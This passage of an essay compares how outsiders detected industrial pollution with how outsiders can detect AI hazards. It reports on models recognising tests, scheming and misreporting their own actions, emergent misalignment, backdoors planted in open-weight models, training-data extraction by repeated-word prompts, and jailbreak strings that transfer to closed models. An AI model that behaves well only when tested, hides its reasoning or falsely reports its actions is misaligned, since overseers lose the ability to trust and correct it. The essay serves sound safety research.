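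This comparison showed that something was wrong, but it did not identify the cause. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and for more than a year gave regulators false technical explanations. Regulators repeated the tests, asked increasingly detailed questions and finally threatened not to approve the company's 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee, against instructions, told California officials that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers. The company admitted the deception on 3 September.

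An outside team could detect the excess emissions by testing three rented cars, but the explanation came from inside the company, under pressure from a regulator that could stop sales. That pressure did not always produce an honest answer. In March 2015 California approved a group of cars with larger engines after engineers from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, falsely assured the state that those cars did not have the same problem. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, a later settlement required Volkswagen to test its vehicles with the type of portable equipment that had revealed the excess emissions.

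### Disclosure without a lawsuit

Lawsuits open records only after someone suspects harm and can afford a lawyer. The US Toxics Release Inventory makes some records public before anyone suspects harm. Congress created it in 1986 through the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires many industrial plants to report every year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the reports.

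A scientist can therefore look up the releases a plant has reported and decide what to test for in the river downstream. That would have helped the family in West Virginia, who had dead cattle but did not know the name of the chemical. Outsiders can also use their own samples to challenge a company's published figures, which they could not do with the answers that the vinyl chloride manufacturers gave NIOSH in a meeting.

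However, companies work out their own figures for the inventory and may use estimates where they have no measurements. The figures give the tonnes released but do not show how much anyone breathed or drank, or who fell ill. The inventory also covers only chemicals that the government has already decided to list. Gaber and colleagues note that the government added 172 PFAS in December 2019, eight years after the public learned that PFOA harmed people.

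### What survives of premise 1

Two ways outsiders found industrial hazards were by sampling without permission and by getting access to exposure and health records. Sampling worked best for showing that a substance was present, but the records were usually needed to show that it made people ill.

Outsiders' access depended heavily on who held the records. A union could open its membership rolls to Selikoff without the manufacturers' consent, whereas Creech's four cases stayed inside Goodrich until the company chose to report them. Pollution science thus also relied on privately held evidence, and it made some of its most important findings only after a union, a court or a law had given outsiders access. Premise 1 therefore cannot support a simple contrast in which pollution was open to outsiders and AI is closed.

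## How an AI hazard differs from a substance in air, soil or blood

Premise 2 is that developers hold most of the evidence of AI hazards. The six questions drawn from the pollution cases are a way to test this premise. AI differs from a pollutant on nearly all of them, and some of the differences help outsiders.

### Hazards that arise before release

An AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, whereas PCBs could not harm an eagle until they had left the factory. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, objects that many AI companies' safety policies follow the same schedule. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, holds that release is "no longer the important barrier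 for harm". In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, he predicts that a capable model with aims its developers did not intend will cause harm during training or internal tests.

Sometimes an AI hazard spreads beyond the developer's own systems, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the victim can then find traces on its own machines. Holz is more concerned with evidence that stays inside the developer, such as the results of tests on prerelease models and of containment experiments, which check whether a model can escape a closed environment. He thinks the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify.

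Developers have withheld models before. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version until November for fear of misuse. The feared harms did not appear, probably in part because people could already get similar models elsewhere. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the delay had been useful, because others could easily replicate the work. Few outsiders could replicate a frontier model now, because training one is so expensive.

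In 2026, AI companies limited several models to selected users. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, to partners for defensive security work. Its partner list named eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. In May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that approved defenders would get a version with fewer guardrails than the public one, though it would still refuse to steal passwords or write malware. An outsider who tests the public version is therefore testing a more restricted system than the one some customers use. In November, OpenAI again restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI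 Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

The gap between public and internal models may be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their products. The sources also describe a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Their claims are hard to check because they are anonymous, but there is some public evidence of the gap. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a published proof without access to the model. The proof shows them that the model is very good at mathematics, but not whether it obeys instructions or tries to escape its tests.

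If companies do stop releasing their strongest models, outsiders will lose even the limited evidence they now get from products, but the hazard will remain. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### How much developers disclose

When evidence does not leave the site, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures this for companies that make general-purpose AI models. It consists of 100 questions, each worth one point, on how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69. The companies fell into three groups:

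| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives IBM 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose little else. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models.

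The companies disclosed least about how they built their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfactorily answered at most three of 34 questions on training data, computing power and other inputs. Companies published many evaluations but often left out details that an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

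The average had been 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, left only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so the drop does not measure how much more secretive companies became. Some companies did publish less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

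The index also leaves out the models that Holz is most concerned about. Wan and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3. Nobody could have learned from a high score what the company was testing internally. The researchers also cannot make a company answer, whereas the law behind the US Toxics Release Inventory requires industrial plants to report their emissions.

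### A dangerous capability has no fixed quantity

A blood sample contains a definite amount of PFOS, so if one laboratory measures it wrongly, a second can find the error. A model's ability to break into a computer has no single correct value, because the result depends on how the tester words the request, what tools the model has, how many attempts it gets and how long it can reason.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) considered it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of the time overlooked important threats or failed to bring out a model's full capabilities, and inferred that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. A working attack proves that a model has the ability to produce one, but a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks it, because a cleverer prompt might have succeeded.

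AI testers can miss abilities that their prompts fail to bring out, much as chemists can miss substances too scarce for their instruments to register. Chemists can usually state the smallest amount they would have detected, but AI testers cannot say how much ability they missed. They can bring out more of it if they have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train the model further. Customers who use a closed model through its API usually don't have a version without safety training.

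Time and money also limit what outside testers can find. Axios reports that some now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one API connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. The most useful tests are also becoming more expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive says one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A single vulnerability could therefore cost as much as all the road tests that exposed Volkswagen.

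### Models that change or disappear

Søren Jensen could measure PCBs in a feather from 1944 because a museum had kept it. Someone who doubted his result could have asked for another piece of the same feather. But someone testing a commercial chatbot may not be able to test the same model again even a month later.

Brundage and colleagues write that developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, while users also change their behaviour. An accurate audit can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot encourages self-harm, but a colleague repeats the test and doesn't see the problem. The first researcher may have made a mistake, or the company may have changed the product between tests. A published log of changes could show which explanation is right, and companies can earn a point on the transparency index for publishing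 one.

Such a change may fix a problem for users, but if the developer withdraws the old version, outsiders can no longer measure how serious the original problem was. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep their copies. Many leading models can't be downloaded. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that API access was the most common form of release among notable models in 2025. The same article, which summarises Stanford's *AI Index*, notes that even a single system's outputs can vary with the wording of a request and the earlier conversation. A user may therefore be unable to reproduce a harmful answer.

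### Models that recognise a test

A chemical has the same properties in a laboratory as in a river, but an AI model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, which would make it look safer than it is. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make a car run cleanly during a test, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. One is to show a model records of conversations and ask which came from tests and which from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models told the two apart at rates well above chance. The other way is to have a second model read the first one's reasoning and count how often the reasoning mentions, unprompted, that the model might be in a test.

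Published rates for these unprompted mentions vary widely. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found them in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies how models exploit loopholes in their tasks, found an "extremely low" rate in its own tests. Both rates are only minimums for how often models recognise a test, because a model can do so without mentioning it. They are also weak evidence about newer models. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. If the sources are right, counting mentions will become less informative as models improve.

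Asking models to sort conversations also has problems. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 11.25% of the variation in measured awareness depended on which model had produced the examples of real use, which was enough to change the ranking of the models under test. A prompt that measured one model's awareness well could give results near chance on another. So evaluation awareness, like the other capabilities, has no fixed quantity.

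Researchers are also uncertain how much this awareness changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reviews the evidence. Models that mention a test often behave more safely, but the two tendencies may occur in the same models without one causing the other. In a 2025 experiment, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Similar edits to open-weight models in a 2026 study had small effects at most. The concern is well founded for some models and kinds of behaviour, but nobody has shown that it applies to all tests.

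*The Evaluation Differential* describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research to train models to stop scheming, that is, secretly pursuing aims of their own. The models acted covertly less often afterwards, but they had also become more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. An outsider who sees only the outputs can't tell how much of it did. Apollo Research (2026) says that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with this problem.

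Road tests revealed the emissions that Volkswagen's software hid in laboratory tests. The equivalent for AI would be to study how people use a model in practice, but researchers would usually need the developer's usage data to do this.

### Whether a catastrophe would give a low dose first

Detecting a pollutant early is useful because low exposure often comes before widespread illness. Scientists could measure PFOS in wildlife and the thinning of the ozone layer before anyone had found widespread illness from either, so governments could act on these measurements while much of the harm was still avoidable.

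A catastrophic AI failure, such as a highly capable model escaping its developer's control, might not have this early stage. A model slightly too weak to defeat the controls does not escape at all, but a slightly stronger one might escape completely. The stronger model might also be better at recognising tests and hiding its intentions. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working. Outsiders would see fewer warning signs as the danger grew, whereas the concentration of a pollutant generally rises with exposure.

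Pollution can also be sudden. Years of sampling the air around the pesticide plant at Bhopal would not have shown a slow rise towards the concentration reached on the night of the gas leak. Small leaks and faulty equipment inside a plant are more useful warnings of such an accident.

Near misses, events that could have caused serious damage but did not, might serve the same purpose for AI. On this view, models will fail in small ways before they fail catastrophically, and people will have time to learn from the small failures. Two events in 2026 lend this view some support, since the Hugging Face break-in and the deception that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra both came to light without a catastrophe. Hobbhahn's prediction also supports it, because if a model does harm during internal tests, its developer can notice before release.

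A near miss is harder to interpret than a dose of a pollutant. Officials in Flint could compare the lead in tap water with a federal limit, but nobody knows how many break-ins, or how serious, would mean that a catastrophe was close. A period without near misses is also hard to interpret, because the developer may have solved the problem or its models may have become better at concealing it. And alarms can be false, as OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 seem to have been.

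A near miss shows that a kind of failure can happen, but the absence of near misses is poor evidence that it won't. Near misses are worth collecting because there may be no better warning. Most will occur on developers' own systems, where outsiders will learn of them only if the developer reports them or the model reaches someone else's computer. If near misses are the equivalent of a low dose of a pollutant, this supports premise 2 for the most serious hazards.

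### Where AI is easier to study than pollution

Toxicologists need many animals to separate the effect of a chemical from everything else, because even two eagles differ in age, diet and past exposure. An AI researcher can run identical copies of a model, change one condition and, after enough repeats, attribute a consistent difference to that change. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, for example, compares how often the same models exploit loopholes at different levels of reasoning effort. In the experiments on evaluation awareness, researchers also edited a model's reasoning halfway through a task, which epidemiologists could not do with workers exposed to asbestos.

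These experiments are also fast. A tester with enough computing power can run thousands of trials of an AI model in hours, whereas the study of children exposed to PCBs before birth took over a decade.

Other researchers can quickly adopt a new software test, whereas each laboratory that wanted to measure PFOS needed its own equipment. Li and colleagues built their test for evaluation awareness as an open program that works with any evaluation written for Inspect, a common testing framework. Outsiders can also use AI to search for evidence. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the public documents of six companies for the transparency index. Of the 100 questions for each company, there were on average 13 for which the agent found information that the human team had missed, and eight for which it missed information that the team had found. The researchers had to check the agent's findings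 because some were irrelevant.

AI harms can appear sooner than cancers from asbestos, which take decades to develop. When an AI agent breaks into a computer, the damage can occur the same day, and investigators can look for the cause while the records still exist. Harms that build up over many conversations, such as emotional dependence, may take longer to recognise.

Most of these advantages depend on having the model. Anyone who has downloaded its weights can keep an identical copy and repeat an experiment at will. An API customer can work just as quickly but has to trust that the developer has not changed the model between tests. No outsider can experiment on an unreleased model without the developer's help. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for unreleased models and weakest for downloadable ones.

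## What can be found by querying a public model

Outsiders can test the closed models that developers sell less fully than downloadable models, but they cannot test unreleased models at all. Anyone with an account can query a closed model and record the answers. This access is the first reason to doubt premise 3, which holds that public access, open-weight models and visible incidents do not make up for the evidence that developers keep to themselves. Outsiders have already found faults in closed models that the developers then studied and tried to fix.

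### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 a team including Owain Evans reported that training a model to do one bad thing could make it misbehave in many other ways. They called this emergent misalignment. The work relied on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. OpenAI sold this as a service. A customer uploaded examples, OpenAI trained a private copy of the model on them, and the customer could then question the copy without seeing its weights.

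In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the work, Evans (2025) describes how the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which a novice asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight neutral questions unrelated to programming. When they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, the model sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. Other answers expressed admiration for the Nazis or gave dangerous advice.

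The team also trained copies of the model on altered examples to find out what caused the misalignment. Copies trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason, showed almost no misalignment. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was harming a user who did not know it. The team also ruled out having simply removed the safety training, because the original model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

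GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only some of the time. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them substantially more often. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the test on both closed models through OpenAI's service, when they were more than a year old. It also tested two open-weight models, Qwen3 and the newer Qwen3.5. For each model, it compared the original with a copy trained on insecure code and a copy trained on secure code, and collected 30 answers to each of the eight questions. Training on insecure code made all four models less aligned.

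Four months after the original finding, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reported the same effect with other kinds of bad training. A copy of GPT-4o trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. OpenAI could also examine the model's internal activity, which the outside team could not. It found a pattern that grew stronger in misaligned copies and that normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Further training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to zero. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credit the outside team with the discovery in the full paper by OpenAI's staff, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

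Outsiders are losing the ability to test OpenAI's models by fine-tuning them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is withdrawing, it closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and nobody can start a new fine-tuning job after 6 January 2027. The discovery required no special agreement with OpenAI, but it depended on a product that the company could stop selling.

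### Actions that o3 had not taken

In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, sometimes claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. A tester who knows which tools a model has can catch such a claim from the model's answers. If the model cannot run code, for example, any claim that it ran a program to check its answer is false.

Transluce's report, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, is only a partial example of public access, because Transluce needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the model before its release. But the model's false claims appeared in ordinary answers, so customers could look for them once o3 was on sale.

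OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) cites the report and describes what the company did about the problem in o3's successor, GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI gave the new model tasks that it could not complete, such as answering a question about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting this. In tests, the share of deceptive answers fell sharply:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Programming task with an obstacle that cannot be overcome | 47% | 17% |
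| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

These tests were designed to provoke deception, so they do not show how often users encountered it. To estimate that, OpenAI ran an automatic monitor over the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations chosen to represent real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's. An outsider without access to the conversations or the reasoning could have discovered the deception but not produced these figures.

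### Training data from ChatGPT

An older case shows how much can depend on the tester's choice of prompt. Language models memorise some of their training text, which may include private information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested whether outsiders could extract such text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, a rival of OpenAI.

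The researchers first gave the model random snippets of text to continue, a method that had worked on other models. They collected 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to passages copied from the web, compared with 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model that had not been trained for chat. Chat training therefore seemed to have largely prevented such copying.

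Researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then produced other text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied from its training data. To identify the copies, the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Queries costing $200 yielded more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, including a real person's email signature with contact details. The true amount of copying was probably larger, because the researchers could not recognise text from private or deleted pages missing from their collection.

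Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days before they published. Other people noticed the same odd behaviour that August but had nothing to compare the text with, so they did not realise that it came from the training data.

The attack was specific to that model, but other models share the underlying weakness. *Retracing the Past* (2025) used a different method on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and reached a verbatim extraction rate of up to 22.2% without knowledge of the training data.

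### How rare a failure a test can detect

In all three cases the testers found a failure. It is harder to know what to conclude when they find none. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of queries. One query then has a chance of 1 − p of showing no failure, and n independent queries have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of showing none. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, a tester can ask which value of p would bring this chance down to 5%:

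(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if n queries show no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A model with a higher rate would have passed the test less than one time in 20.

| Queries without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion queries |
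|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 in 80 | 12.5 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

A researcher who sends 10,000 queries has only a 1% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million responses. In a service with over a billion weekly users, the same fault would occur more than 1,000 times a week even if each user sent only one message. A fault this rare still matters when it is serious, such as when the model encourages a suicidal user to make an attempt.

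The calculation also assumes that the queries are independent. The emergent misalignment tests used 240 answers per copy, 30 to each of eight questions. If all the answers had been harmless, researchers would have learned a good deal about how the copy responds to those eight questions but little about how it responds to others.

Researchers also have to notice the failure. Three million answers are too many to read, so they use another model to grade them, as in the 2026 study of emergent misalignment, which used GPT-4o. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a fault that occurs once in a million answers would produce about three real failures among some 3,000 false alarms. Developers get false alarms too. When OpenAI tested its deception monitor on examples with known labels, about a fifth of the answers that the monitor flagged were not deceptive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System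 Card* attributes a poor score on hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which the company's rules allow.

The cost of large tests varies widely between models. Nasr and colleagues paid $2 per million tokens of output for one of OpenAI's cheaper models, so three million answers of 500 tokens each would have cost $3,000. At the $120 per million that OpenAI charged for an early version of GPT-4 that handled long texts, the same answers would have cost $180,000. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that such costs kept some researchers out, although several developers offered subsidised access. Researchers who can afford the queries may still run into limits on the number per account, which Charnock and colleagues warn can prevent statistically significant results.

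### Prompts that resemble real use

A test that finds no failures is evidence of a low failure rate only for the kind of query the tester sent. Someone who had tried only random snippets of text on ChatGPT would have concluded that it hardly ever revealed its training data. Researchers found that asking it to repeat a word could make it do so, but the results depended on the word. Asking it to repeat "company" produced training data 164 times as often as asking it to repeat "know".

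*Emergent Misalignment* also describes a model deliberately made harder to test. It was trained to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and it then showed misalignment only when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger could send a million ordinary questions without seeing anything wrong. The 3/n rule would still give a correct upper limit on the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it would not protect against someone who knew the trigger.

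Testers can use difficult prompts to find failures faster, but then the failure rate no longer describes ordinary use. OpenAI's tests on delusions, mania and emotional dependence center on cases that its models handled badly. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent average use. If an outsider finds that a chatbot mishandles 5% of such prompts, she cannot tell how many people have received a harmful answer without knowing how often users write such messages and how they word them.

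OpenAI can draw its test prompts from real conversations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* uses conversations with an earlier model to estimate that about one in 2,100 of the new model's outputs will violate the company's harassment policy (99.9534% will not). At that rate, 10,000 prompts drawn from such conversations would have a 99% chance of producing at least one violation. An outside scientist could probably afford that many queries, but she doesn't have the conversations to draw them from.

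A good set of test prompts can give results close to those from real use. On fixed prompts that resembled users' messages, GPT-5's main chat model scored 64% lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. But OpenAI knew what its users' messages looked like when it wrote the prompts, and it could check the result against real traffic afterwards. An outsider may write equally good prompts but can't check whether the results match real use.

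### Filters, hidden reasoning and version changes

Charnock and colleagues point out that a commercial product's safeguards, such as filters, may hide what the model can do. If the product refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the test shows that the safeguards worked on that attempt, but not whether the model has the knowledge. The difference matters if a criminal later gets around the filter or somebody steals the weights.

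A tester may not know which model answered. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, software called a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message in ChatGPT. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions took over. Someone who typed hundreds of test questions into ChatGPT could therefore have measured a weaker model than she intended. She could have avoided this by choosing a model through the API, but she would then have been testing something different from what most people used.

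Outsiders could not exactly repeat some of OpenAI's tests. The company tested GPT-5 for dangerous capabilities at the highest verbosity setting, which controls the length of answers. The API did not offer that setting, and OpenAI acknowledged that changing the verbosity could alter the results.

Customers usually cannot read the full reasoning of a closed model, so they may find a false answer without learning why the model gave it. The model may have made an error, or it may have given the answer after its own reasoning reached the opposite conclusion. Only the second would count as deception under OpenAI's definition, which is an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to notice when a model has recognised that it is being tested, as GPT-5 did in 14% of samples in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system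 card)*.

Version changes are a further obstacle to testing a public model. In 2025, after a new version of GPT-4o proved sycophantic, OpenAI withdrew it and changed the standing instructions for the version left in service. Even OpenAI's published figures can go out of date when a model changes. The GPT-5 system card notes that its results for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch.

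The API offers a partial remedy, because customers can request a dated version of a model, such as the 17 December 2024 version of o1, until the developer retires it. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o1 and o3-mini. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in use when Nasr and colleagues found the flaw has been unavailable since September 2024, so outsiders can no longer repeat the experiment on it.

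Other developers have caused similar problems. Harrington and Vermeulen examined six, including Google, Anthropic and Midjourney, and found that most did not make it clear enough when they had changed a model or added a filter.

### Hazards that querying detects and misses

Premise 3 is too pessimistic about detecting common faults in released models. Querying detects them well when they appear in a single answer and the tester has something to check that answer against, such as a list of the model's tools or a copy of the web. It also works well for finding discrimination in tasks such as hiring. A single bad answer is enough to prove that a rare fault exists, if somebody thinks of the right prompt.

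Querying a model is much better at revealing hazards than at showing that the model is safe. Millions of queries can miss a fault if its trigger is unknown, and a filter can hide a dangerous ability from everyone who uses the product as intended. Emotional dependence may develop over months of conversation, so a test of single questions will miss it. A tester's own queries also cannot show how many people have been exposed to a hazard or harmed by it.

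Outsiders cannot query a model that its developer has not released to customers. Querying a released model also cannot reveal what it did during training or internal tests, such as breaking into another organisation's computers. This objection therefore does not refute premise 3 for those hazards, and outsiders need other evidence to detect them.

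## What can be learned from models anyone can download

Filters, hidden reasoning and version changes hinder anyone who tests a closed model, but they are much less of a problem once a developer publishes the weights. A downloaded model is the closest thing in AI to Jensen's eagle feathers, because an outsider can keep it, examine its internals and give an identical copy to a rival laboratory. The better downloadable models represent closed ones, the more they weaken premise 3.

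### What the weights allow

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers. A researcher with the weights can record these numbers, look for patterns that accompany a behaviour, and alter those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI did this with its own closed model to explain emergent misalignment. Anyone with enough hardware can do the same with an open-weight model.

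Anyone with the weights can also compute the exact probability of every possible next token, whereas APIs return few of these values or none. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes how researchers worked through each book, calculating at each point how likely a model was to continue the text word for word. For some books, Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised about ten times as much text as the researchers had expected in the worst case.

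In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Irvine, gave a Llama 3 model the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and recovered nearly the whole book. Popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them. Retraining a later version, Llama 3.1, could undo its safeguards against such copying. The team traced this to changes in a tiny fraction of the weights, mostly in the lower layers. A customer who retrained a closed model through an API might see the copying return but could not find out which weights had changed.

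Testers can also remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them, though some open-weight models refuse so little that this is hardly necessary. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible weapons uses when the non-profit SaferAI tested it. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI could therefore measure hacking ability only for GLM-5.2.

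Nobody can change or withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists this permanence among the benefits of open weights. Researchers could still experiment on Llama 2 in 2025, two years after its release, whereas OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had revealed its training data.

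Open-weight models can also be cheaper to test. AISI estimated that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the same budget, an outsider could run about 70 times as many trials with DeepSeek's model as with Claude. If none of the trials showed a failure, the highest plausible failure rate would be about 70 times lower.

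But weights are hard to interpret, and someone who has them can still miss a hidden behaviour. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to plant a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models. When triggered, the model leaked a project's login credentials. In another experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

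A downloaded copy may also differ from the original, because others can alter a model and republish it. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to check a model's cryptographic signature before studying its behaviour, since behavioural tests cannot show where a file came from.

### Training data that anyone can inspect

Open-weight models usually come without their training data, as Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* points out. Researchers can recover some of it from the weights, as they did with the books, but failing to extract a text does not prove that the model wasn't trained on it. When developers publish the training data, researchers can search it for the text directly.

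In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that such a search had found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. LAION, a German non-profit, had published LAION-5B in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers had used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

Because possessing such images is illegal, Thiel could not download the pictures and look through them. He used LAION's own scores for unsafe content to select suspicious entries, then checked their links with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because the tool recognises only known images and many links no longer worked.

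LAION withdrew the dataset that month and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Thiel had been able to search it without permission from LAION or from the companies that had trained models on its list, which no outsider could have done with a secret dataset. He found a hazard in the data, but his count could not show how much any model had learned from the images.

### From open models to closed ones

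Toxicologists face a similar problem when they test a chemical on rats to protect people. Rats share much of their biology with people, but not all of it. To set a safe dose for people, regulators commonly divide the dose that did no harm to animals by ten to allow for differences between species, then by ten again for differences between people.

Maltoni found a rare liver cancer in rats exposed to vinyl chloride, and the same cancer later turned up in workers. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in male rats, but through a process in rat urine that does not occur in people, and in 2000 the US government removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens. Knowing how a chemical causes harm therefore makes it easier to judge whether an animal result applies to people.

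Open and closed language models also have similar designs and share a large amount of training text from the web. Some faults, such as emergent misalignment, have appeared in both.

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran a stronger test. They used the weights of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, to calculate strings of apparent nonsense that made it comply with harmful requests. The method needed a model's weights, so they could not have used it directly on closed models. But the strings also worked on about half the requests they tried with GPT-4, two-thirds with Google's PaLM 2, and only about 2% with Anthropic's Claude 2. Vicuna had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, which may help explain why the strings worked on OpenAI's models.

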